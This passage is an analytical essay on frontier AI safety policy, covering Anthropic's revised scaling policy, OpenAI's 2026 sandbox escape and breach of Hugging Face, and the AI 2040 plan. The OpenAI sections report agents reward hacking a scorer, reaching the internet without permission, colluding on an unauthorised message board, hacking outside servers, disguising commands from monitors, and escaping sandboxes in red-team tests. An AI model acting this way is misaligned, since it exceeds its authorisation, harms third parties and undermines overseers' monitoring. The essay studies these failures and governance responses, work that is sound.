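These conditions are narrow. "Highly capable" means a model has passed the threshold for automating AI research, so neither promise would delay a model just because it could help someone build a weapon. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has one close rival with poor safeguards, which is roughly the situation it rewrote the policy to prepare for.

### Anthropic's reasons

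Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. It had found the thresholds much more ambiguous than it expected, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company couldn't meet the highest requirements alone. For the third reason, it cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible".

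Holden Karnofsky, who had questioned Yudkowsky about MIRI's strategy in 2013, led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) explains that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from states by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Staff could either bet on projects that were unlikely to succeed or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement didn't take effect soon.

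He also felt that the old rules were putting pressure on the company's risk assessments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, explains that a company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if the declaration would force the company to pause.

### Chemical and biological weapons

The threshold for chemical and biological weapons that people already know how to make is the only one that has led Anthropic to adopt a new level of safeguards. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use such a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.

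Anthropic began with tests that are quick to run, and by early 2026 its models passed most of them. Anthropic could then no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the risk wasn't necessarily high, because a model can answer questions about a pathogen without being able to guide a beginner through months of laboratory work. Anthropic therefore supported a large randomised trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous too. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

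The company had acted well before then. Under the 2023 rules, a model needed stronger safeguards if it did well enough on specified tests. Version 2.0 reversed the burden of proof, requiring Anthropic to make a case that a model was far enough below the threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic decided it could no longer make that case and put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

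The most visible of these safeguards are classifiers, separate AI models that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous material as Claude produces it. In 2024, Anthropic had planned three more layers: access rules for trusted users such as safety testers, slower checks for attacks the first filters missed, and a procedure for quickly repairing the filters when someone finds a way around them.

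Acting without proof made sense because these safeguards were a fairly small burden. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing an unguarded model would cause a loss of 100 if it had the dangerous ability, and that filters would prevent nearly all of that loss while causing a loss of 1 themselves. The filters are worthwhile if the chance that the model has the ability is above about 1%. A long pause that caused a loss of 60 would be worthwhile only if the chance were above 60%. A test result that leaves the chance between 5% and 40% therefore justifies the filters but not the pause. Anthropic faced a requirement like the filters at ASL-3 and expected to face one like the pause at ASL-4.

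The threshold for novel weapons has changed more. In February 2026, a model would have crossed it if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing make a weapon that could do far more damage than Covid-19. Since May, a model has had to be able to replace scarce expertise, letting a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic also lowered the required damage to a level comparable with Covid-19 or worse.

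The new wording is clearer, because testers can picture replacing a specialist more easily than "significantly" helping a team. It also sets a higher bar for the model. A system that saved a well-funded team a year of work without replacing the specialist would arguably have crossed the old threshold but wouldn't cross the new one. Anthropic still requires testers to compare the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so competitors' releases can't make a new model look harmless.

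Crossing this threshold would require Anthropic to apply protections at least as strong as the current ones to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying ways someone might make such a weapon, and share its policy advice with governments. It wouldn't require Anthropic to pause.

### Thresholds that blur or go missing

The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to apply. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at the time, which was the ability to fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely. It added that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

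Under version 3.4, a model can cross the remaining threshold in either of two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress reaches twice its fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, provided that automation is a plausible main cause and further acceleration is likely. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year makes training 9 times as effective, a doubled year makes it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

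In its November study of Anthropic, METR estimated close to a doubling, but the threshold lies well inside the estimate's margin of error. METR also compared recent progress with a period that may have been unusually slow, while Anthropic's policy calls for comparison with the fastest earlier period. Two honest assessors could therefore read the study and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

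In July the company also decided that the second route wouldn't apply if AI only kept overall progress steady by offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect recursive self-improvement, but it means AI could do a large share of the research before triggering this part of the test.

Anthropic has responded to blurred thresholds by relying less on test scores and asking developers for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. This resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lets assessors weigh evidence that the policy's writers didn't anticipate. But Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good argument. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*,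 warn that when staff work under time pressure and AI systems help write the documents, a company may have a coherent safety case that its decision-makers don't really understand. They propose testing whether the person who approves a model can explain and challenge the argument for it.

A policy can also lack a threshold that it turns out to need. Earlier versions had kept cyberattacks under assessment without setting a formal threshold for them, and Anthropic removed the references to them in version 3.0. Six weeks later it restricted access to Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. No threshold in the policy required this, and version 3.4 still has none for cyberattacks. Anthropic's judgement worked better here than its rules, which is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that nobody can write the right rules far in advance, but also a reason to worry about a company with worse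 judgement.

### Anthropic as its own judge

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company.

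The policy requires an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public Risk Report leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. Williams and Freund complain that the company sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact.

Anthropic is subject to some checks. At least 200 employees see the complete report, and staff can report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic has followed its procedures, but it does not assess whether the company's judgements were sound. Since April the trustees have been able to demand an outside review of any Risk Report. They must approve the reviewers, who must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to anyone there.

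Anthropic defends the limited role of outsiders by pointing out that no well-established organisations do this kind of review. That defence became weaker when METR studied the company from the inside and disagreed with its August Risk Report about the pace of Anthropic's research. METR's work shows that outsiders can do such a review and may reach a different answer on the threshold that makes their review compulsory, though this one disagreement doesn't show that Anthropic hid anything.

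### A pledge that rivals make expensive

Losing the pause pledge angered people who had relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. A commenter on the forum version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the policy, unlike vaguer promises, was an explicit commitment he should hold them to. Yudkowsky, quoted in a forum copy of thezvi's post, said he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. A reader there asked where he had called it empty beforehand.

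Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if competitors didn't follow. He accepts that the company let people think otherwise. But Anthropic broadened the warning in 2024. In 2023 it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could loosen them if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Someone who had read only the 2023 version had good reason to feel misled.

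Anthropic mainly argues that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. This may be true, but any company could make the same argument. Karnofsky adds that when nobody can prove the danger, a lone pause would look like a false alarm. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a report admitting to an unacceptable risk won't attract the same attention if the company releases the model anyway.

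Even so, they mildly favour the new policy. They think Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why, and they prefer the last. Anthropic could also have pledged to pause for a fixed period. A two-month pause would cost a company a roughly known amount, while a promise to wait until the weights are safe from every state could put it out of business. In late 2026 Anthropic decided to delay a training run by at least six weeks, though no rule required it, which suggests that it could have kept a limited promise.

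OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and rewritten in April 2025, has similar problems. It uses two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI found the lower threshold ambiguous as well, and in July 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biological risk without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice. An internal group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees them. The 2025 version still promised to halt development at the Critical level until OpenAI had worked out suitable safeguards. OpenAI first declared that a model had reached that level in September 2026, for cyberattacks. But the 2025 version also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protection,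 as long as OpenAI said so publicly and judged that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk.

### Who can untie the knot

Karnofsky regrets that people saw the original policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast". Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The plan worked because only the crew could untie him. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trustees.

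Anthropic has several times removed or narrowed a requirement shortly before it might have applied. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define tests for the next level before building models at the current one, although the same version of the policy added some higher thresholds. On 14 May 2025 it stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to cover sophisticated insiders, and it put the standard into effect later that month. It argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model made little difference. In February 2026 it removed a threshold that it was finding hard to rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks from misaligned models, though the company had already chosen to publish a report on sabotage risk.

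The timing could be innocent, since people discover what is wrong with a rule when they have to apply it. Karnofsky had been arguing for the 2026 changes for about a year and says he wasn't reacting to high risk from current models. But a company that wanted to escape its commitments would make changes at the same times, so outsiders can't tell from the dates which explanation is right.

The policy did change what Anthropic built. Karnofsky believes the company wouldn't have made its models so resistant to misuse without a very similar policy, because the work needed help from busy teams all over the company and the policy gave them a shared deadline. He had always thought this depended only on a company's wish to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own standard, not on ironclad promises. That seems right for standards a company can meet, but when it can't meet one, it can avoid the embarrassment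 by changing the standard instead.

Outside enforcement would fix this. Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic, by its own logic, should be pressing harder for regulation. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, has since called for compulsory independent testing of the most powerful models and for government power to block their release. He thinks laws written in 2023 or 2024 might well have missed the most important risks. Anthropic had the same problem with its own thresholds.

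A smaller reform, which wouldn't need a law, would be to make looser rules take effect only six months after publication. Anthropic must publish each new version of the policy no later than the day it takes effect, so it can drop a requirement on the same day it would otherwise have to comply. With the delay, Anthropic could still correct its mistakes, but it couldn't loosen the rules in time for a model it was about to release.

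## OpenAI's plan to learn from deployment and the incidents of 2026

Anthropic specified in advance which dangers would make it change course. OpenAI also set thresholds, but its broader plan was to release AI systems and watch for what went wrong. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* proposed "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", with more caution as its systems came closer to AGI. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers, and by the end of September OpenAI had twice paused training of its most advanced models.

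### The 2023 plan

OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would give people time to adapt and governments time to regulate. It also said its best safety work had come from studying its most capable models, so safety and capability often had to advance together, though it wanted safety to advance faster. It planned to use AI to help people monitor other AI systems. OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans if releasing models began to do more harm than good, but it didn't say how anyone would measure that.

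Releasing weaker systems helps only if mistakes appear while they are still small, someone notices them, and someone with the authority to act does so before the next system is much stronger. OpenAI weakened its own case by predicting that even a transition that began slowly would probably move quickly in its final stages. If so, the company would have the least time to apply its lessons when they mattered most.

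In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared OpenAI's statement to a hypothetical ExxonMobil promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. A company can make such a promise sincerely and carry on as before, because it decides when the threat has become real. OpenAI did endorse independent audits before releases and public standards for when to stop a training run, and it thought independent review before training might become important at some point.

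### Ten weeks from the first sign

In May and June 2026 OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It ran their agents in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and mostly meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

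| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents leaving messages and using the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; on-call staff decide that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | Security staff open an incident after an outage, then repair the service; tests resume |
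| 8 July | Agents regain contact with each other and with the internet |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

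The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must break into software and retrieve hidden data. Some of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got it. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got the data, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

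The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They also got into software run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data.

Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI knew about it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and notified law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On the day OpenAI linked the attack to its models, it published its post about a smaller failure during internal use of a long-running model, saying the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

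### What OpenAI foresaw and what it left unguarded

OpenAI had foreseen the general danger. Its safety framework had a threshold for cyberattacks, and it ran ExploitGym to measure how capable its models were. It had known for a decade about reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. It had also built monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

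Those monitors were not running on the July tests. OpenAI later ran the current version of the monitors on the records and found that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests also lacked the safeguards on OpenAI's public products. In a later experiment, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software made a model over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

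OpenAI had put its monitors mainly on large training runs and on models its staff used for work, because it thought these carried the most risk. The 2023 plan also focused on what people would learn after a release. The July failure came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release, during a test meant to inform safety decisions. Measuring a dangerous ability usually requires removing some of the safeguards that would hide it, so a test can be more dangerous than ordinary use.

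The sandbox also failed, although OpenAI had tested it. The company had assumed that agents in separate sandboxes would work alone and that agents with impossible tasks would stop, but training had encouraged some of them to do the opposite. In one run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings when their tools didn't work, and OpenAI sometimes rewarded them when the probing succeeded.

Other organisations made similar containment mistakes. OpenAI later disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests its models, had run hacking exercises that were supposed to be offline, but a configuration mistake let the models reach the public internet. Anthropic and Meta also said that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

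People inside OpenAI had noticed the behaviour six weeks before the attack. But the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what contact between agents could lead to. They treated the problem as a faulty service, repaired it and let the tests resume. The error appeared while it was small, as the 2023 plan required, but nobody who understood it stopped the tests.

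### The August pause and the release of Astra

After the attack, OpenAI suspended research in which its advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each job before restarting it. Its next flagship model, Astra, had no part in the attack. But on 7 August, OpenAI said Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework, and delayed parts of the model's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

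On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and moved staff to security and alignment work. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure.

It did report that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed amount of computing power, a company that monitors everything can therefore run about 17% fewer tests (1 / 1.2 is about 83%). That is a substantial reduction for a precaution that usually finds nothing, but it seems small compared with halting research for weeks.

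OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also said in the post that its safeguards were good enough for release. To its credit, OpenAI had slowed down on suspicion, before its promise to halt development at this level strictly applied. But by the time it confirmed that the model had reached this level, it had also decided that it didn't need to halt any further work.

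OpenAI's evidence that it had learned from the July attack included a new test built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of trials when run without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

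The warning was necessary because even 300 trials with no break-in attempts can't rule out a true rate of about 1%. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. At a rate of 1%, about 100 of every 10,000 agents would try to break in, and in July a single agent's request for help started the main message board.

### The September pause and GPT-6.2 Astra

In September another research model got limited internet access because of a configuration error. This time OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and most other use of its most capable models. Around the same time it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

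OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, but didn't announce this until about three weeks later. During the pause it barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to escape from their sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the faults the agents found, and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. One reader of an essay about the July attack had asked why OpenAI hadn't simply run its tests on computers with no internet connection.

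METR and Redwood reported more problems on 22 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says their pilot review found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. By then, the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

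In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyberattacks and that it was the company's first public model to reach the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded by widening its monitoring and tightening its filters.

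OpenAI had already made several changes to its internal work. It now monitored all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. If the monitors raised an alert of the highest severity, staff had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. The company also trained its models to stop when a task was impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

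The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7% of a year, though they covered different work and some runs waited longer. Business Standard reports that OpenAI said the September pause hurt its competitive position. In November the company asked for common standards so that cautious developers wouldn't fall behind competitors.

### A safety case for continuing to train

In September OpenAI also proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. Companies in safety-critical industries have long made such cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties them to the deployment of a system, while *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies them to development, including training. This extension is important because a case that covered only release would not have applied to the model behind the July attack.

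OpenAI's August description of its safeguards suggests what a case for training would have to cover. A developer would need evidence that the model seldom attempts unauthorised actions, that the sandbox will contain it if it does, and that monitors and staff will stop it in time if the sandbox fails. The developer would also have to argue that all this will remain true as training makes the model more capable. Barrett and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they tried out a safety case for a coding agent at a fictional robotics company. Their case had to allow for the delay between detecting a problem and responding to it, and for growth in the agent's abilities during the period the case covered.

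The developer can measure some of this, such as how often a model attacks a decoy or how quickly staff respond to an alert. But it has to judge whether the decoys resemble real targets, whether the model can detect that it is being tested, and how much risk is acceptable.

It is also hard to measure whether the safeguards would fail together. Suppose the model's training, the sandbox and the monitors each fail in 5% of dangerous situations (these numbers are invented). If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.0125% of those situations, or one in 8,000. But if one mistake disables all three in 1% of them, the risk is at least 80 times as high. In July, the monitors and the product safeguards were both off because OpenAI had decided to treat internal tests as less risky.

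Every safety case also relies on simplifications. Barrett and colleagues want developers to list them and argue that each is true enough for the decision. In early July, OpenAI's list would have included the assumption that the agents could not communicate with each other, and the team that had seen the messages in May could have challenged it. Barrett and colleagues also warn that someone may attack the systems that supply the evidence. METR found that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though every example it saw was small.

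The value of a safety case therefore depends heavily on who judges it. OpenAI itself decided when to resume training in August and October. Since July it has written clearer rules about who can stop a run or approve a restart, but those people work for OpenAI, which falls behind its competitors while training is paused. By November OpenAI also had what the blogger Zvi (cited earlier as thezvi) called "somewhat embedded evaluators".

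METR's July investigation shows both the value and the limits of outside review. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand full transcripts and invited them back twice to address gaps they had identified. But OpenAI also chose the dates they could study, which excluded the earlier training incidents, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's planned repairs, and it could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It said it stood by its conclusions, though it had kept in mind that the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. A reviewer with the power to block a training run would need more independence than METR had.

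### Correction or luck

OpenAI can cite considerable evidence that correction worked. The known damage from July was limited, and within weeks OpenAI had extended its monitoring, tightened its sandboxes and changed its training. In September it stopped a much wider range of work after a smaller incident. Its own agents then found escape routes before training resumed, which is much closer to the 2023 plan than learning about a failure from the victim. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already planned to release.

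But planning did little to limit the damage in July. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, not to cause harm for its own sake. Some refused to join the attack, and a few took destructive action to stop others from copying private data. OpenAI hadn't arranged for agents to restrain each other and couldn't have relied on them to do so. Hugging Face, which hadn't agreed to take part in the test, caught the intrusion. A target with weaker security might have taken much longer to detect it.

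In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, judged the incident to be more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, which she thought would begin with agents taking control of an AI company. No scale exists for measuring that distance, and readers questioned how agents could get from hacking servers to seizing power. Her worry about evidence is easier to defend. The July agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people, so investigators could read what most of them had planned. Agents trying to deceive people might leave much less evidence to learn from.

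Luck had much to do with how the events of July ended, though much of what OpenAI did afterwards was to correct its mistakes. The company got better at repairing faults it had found, but it acted on a problem its staff had seen in May only after an attack on outsiders. OpenAI could show that it now learns reliably from deployment by catching the next serious failure itself, before it reaches anyone else, and letting outsiders confirm the repair. It had not done the second of these when it resumed training in October.

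## AI 2040: Plan A and the charge that companies have no plan

OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks mostly cover what to do about the next model. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a plan for the whole route to superintelligence. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, who led the project, as wanting the change to take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

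"AI 2040: Plan A" assumes that the American government makes good decisions throughout, while other countries follow their own interests and cheat when it benefits them. Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he and his coauthors wrote the plan as a story because many plans prove unworkable once someone works out what they would involve. He admires war games for the same reason. Before the Battle of Midway, a Japanese officer playing the Americans hid a fleet to the north and wrecked the attacking force. His superiors dismissed the result because they believed the Americans wouldn't know the attack was coming, but the Americans did know and won the real battle in much the same way.

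### Five options for a president

Kokotajlo worries most about losing control of superintelligence, and next about a few people using it to take power. He ranks a third world war, lost jobs and terrorists with biological weapons lower. In the story, the presidential candidates of 2028 argue over five responses.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can |
| C | Slows down by a few months but stays ahead of China |
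| B | Slows down and also holds China back, through export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| A | Agrees with China on a slower advance that each side can check |
| S | Agrees with China to stop |

Plan C gains so little time because Kokotajlo puts the American lead at only about six months.

According to Lawfare's host, the authors first gave Plan A a 15% chance of happening and raised this to 18% after the attack on Hugging Face. They cut the chance of Plan D from 30% to 20%. In their summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) give a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it, and report that he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Combining that risk with the 18% estimate gives about a 15% chance that the world follows Plan A and avoids catastrophe (0.18 × 0.85).

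A 15% risk is high for a recommended plan. On the invented scale used earlier, building AGI stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 9%. Kokotajlo accepts the comparison with Russian roulette but thinks every alternative is worse. He and his co-authors expect a ban on AGI to collapse, so they don't see never building it as a real option.

### From a deal to a handover

The table draws on *Introducing Plan A* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, and on *A short summary of AI 2040*.

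| Period | Step | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | Congress passes a modest transparency law, and AI dominates the election | A president wants a deal |
| About 2029 | The United States and China declare their AI chips and pause new training | Each can inspect the other's data centres |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models, up to a shared limit | Both governments agree to each rise in the limit |
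| Mid-2030s | Everyone pauses at the level of the best human experts | Researchers solve alignment |
| About 2040 | Governments give AI systems the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons | The AI systems judge that superintelligence is safe to build |

Other countries join in return for access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Each country regulates its own companies.

Compliance depends on counting chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new ones to licensed data centres. They can find most existing ones through sales records and the huge amounts of electricity that large data centres use. "AI 2040: Plan A" predicts that inspectors would locate 98.5% of them. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop, and Rodriguez and Cox report that it would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost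 of a new data centre.

Data centres that serve customers would have slow connections between their chips, which would make training a model on them very inefficient. Research data centres would publish how they train their models, but not the models' weights. Outsiders could then spot a dangerous experiment, or an attempt to make a chatbot secretly favour its owner's politics. Companies would also learn each other's methods, which *AI 2040: Plan A* supports on the grounds that a monopoly on advanced AI would be dangerous. A METR employee argues in *Total research transparency would be nice* that anything less than total transparency would make it harder to know whether people can trust such powerful systems.

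Plan A calculates that a secret project with the remaining 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive military advantage. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast. By that rule, the secret project would work at about one-eighth the speed of one with all the chips. Better chips and algorithms would gradually make cheating easier, and the deal might not last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

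In the story, the world changes quickly even during the slowdown. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have jobs and the rest live on a "citizen's dividend". Countries limit their economic growth to one doubling a year.

### If the deal breaks down

The world would keep building data centres under the deal, so a later race could be much faster than one today. Kokotajlo's rule is that 100 times as much computing power makes research ten times as fast, so a final stretch to superintelligence that would have taken a year would take about five weeks. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, calls this build-up of computing power "dry tinder".

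*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes making the new data centres easy to destroy. The Chinese and US governments would both have switches that could disable them. As a cruder safeguard, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips before its rival's troops arrived. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, Larsen thinks the building programme is a good idea only if secret projects are a serious threat, inspections are reliable and destroying the chips would work.

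*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that governments are unlikely to accept such switches. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are on their way. No such signal exists for a runaway AI project, so a government would have to rely on experts who often disagree. A government might also use the switch for other reasons. For example, if China depended less on AI than the United States did, it could gain an advantage by destroying everyone's chips. The objection is strong because the switches become more dangerous as the plan succeeds. Kokotajlo himself says that once AI does most of the work, destroying the data centres would crash the economy.

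### Who decides what is too dangerous

The same critic complains that the plan contains no procedure for settling disputes. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators are content, but American regulators want a ban because a system that learns new skills after its safety tests could make the tests worthless. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. The critic writes that governments usually sign treaties to avoid having to settle disputes this way.

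One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that open research plus muddling through would still be better than the present situation. He may be right, but that doesn't give either government a reason to put much of its economy at a rival's mercy.

China might not want a deal. *AI 2040: Plan A* predicts that it will agree because it is behind and would fear falling further behind. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Chinese leaders could understand the danger fully and still prefer weaker AI that they control. Friedman adds that a country that leads the world in batteries, solar panels and industrial robots may not think an eight-month lag in AI is fatal. A *Plan A* author replied that if China caught up, the United States would have more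 reason to want a deal. But if both countries expect to win, neither will want one.

Kokotajlo's main precedent is the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly even though the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project. The two countries had a common enemy that was already attacking one of them, but AI companies are not yet that kind of threat to either government.

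American politics could be just as difficult. The authors expect the leading AI companies to oppose the plan strongly, but the story assumes a government that overcomes them. A reader of the announcement asked why a frightened government wouldn't just take over the companies. Kokotajlo's one regret about the story is that nothing important happens until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He also thinks the researcher Richard Ngo may be right that talking so much about a race with China reinforces the idea that somebody can win it.

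Governments could misuse the inspection equipment to read what people ask their AI systems. Under the plan, AI services that keep no records can use computing power equivalent to at most 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Services without that protection could use the equivalent of up to 100 billion, a million times as many. The author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing power went to services that keep no records.

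### Alignment research behind locked doors

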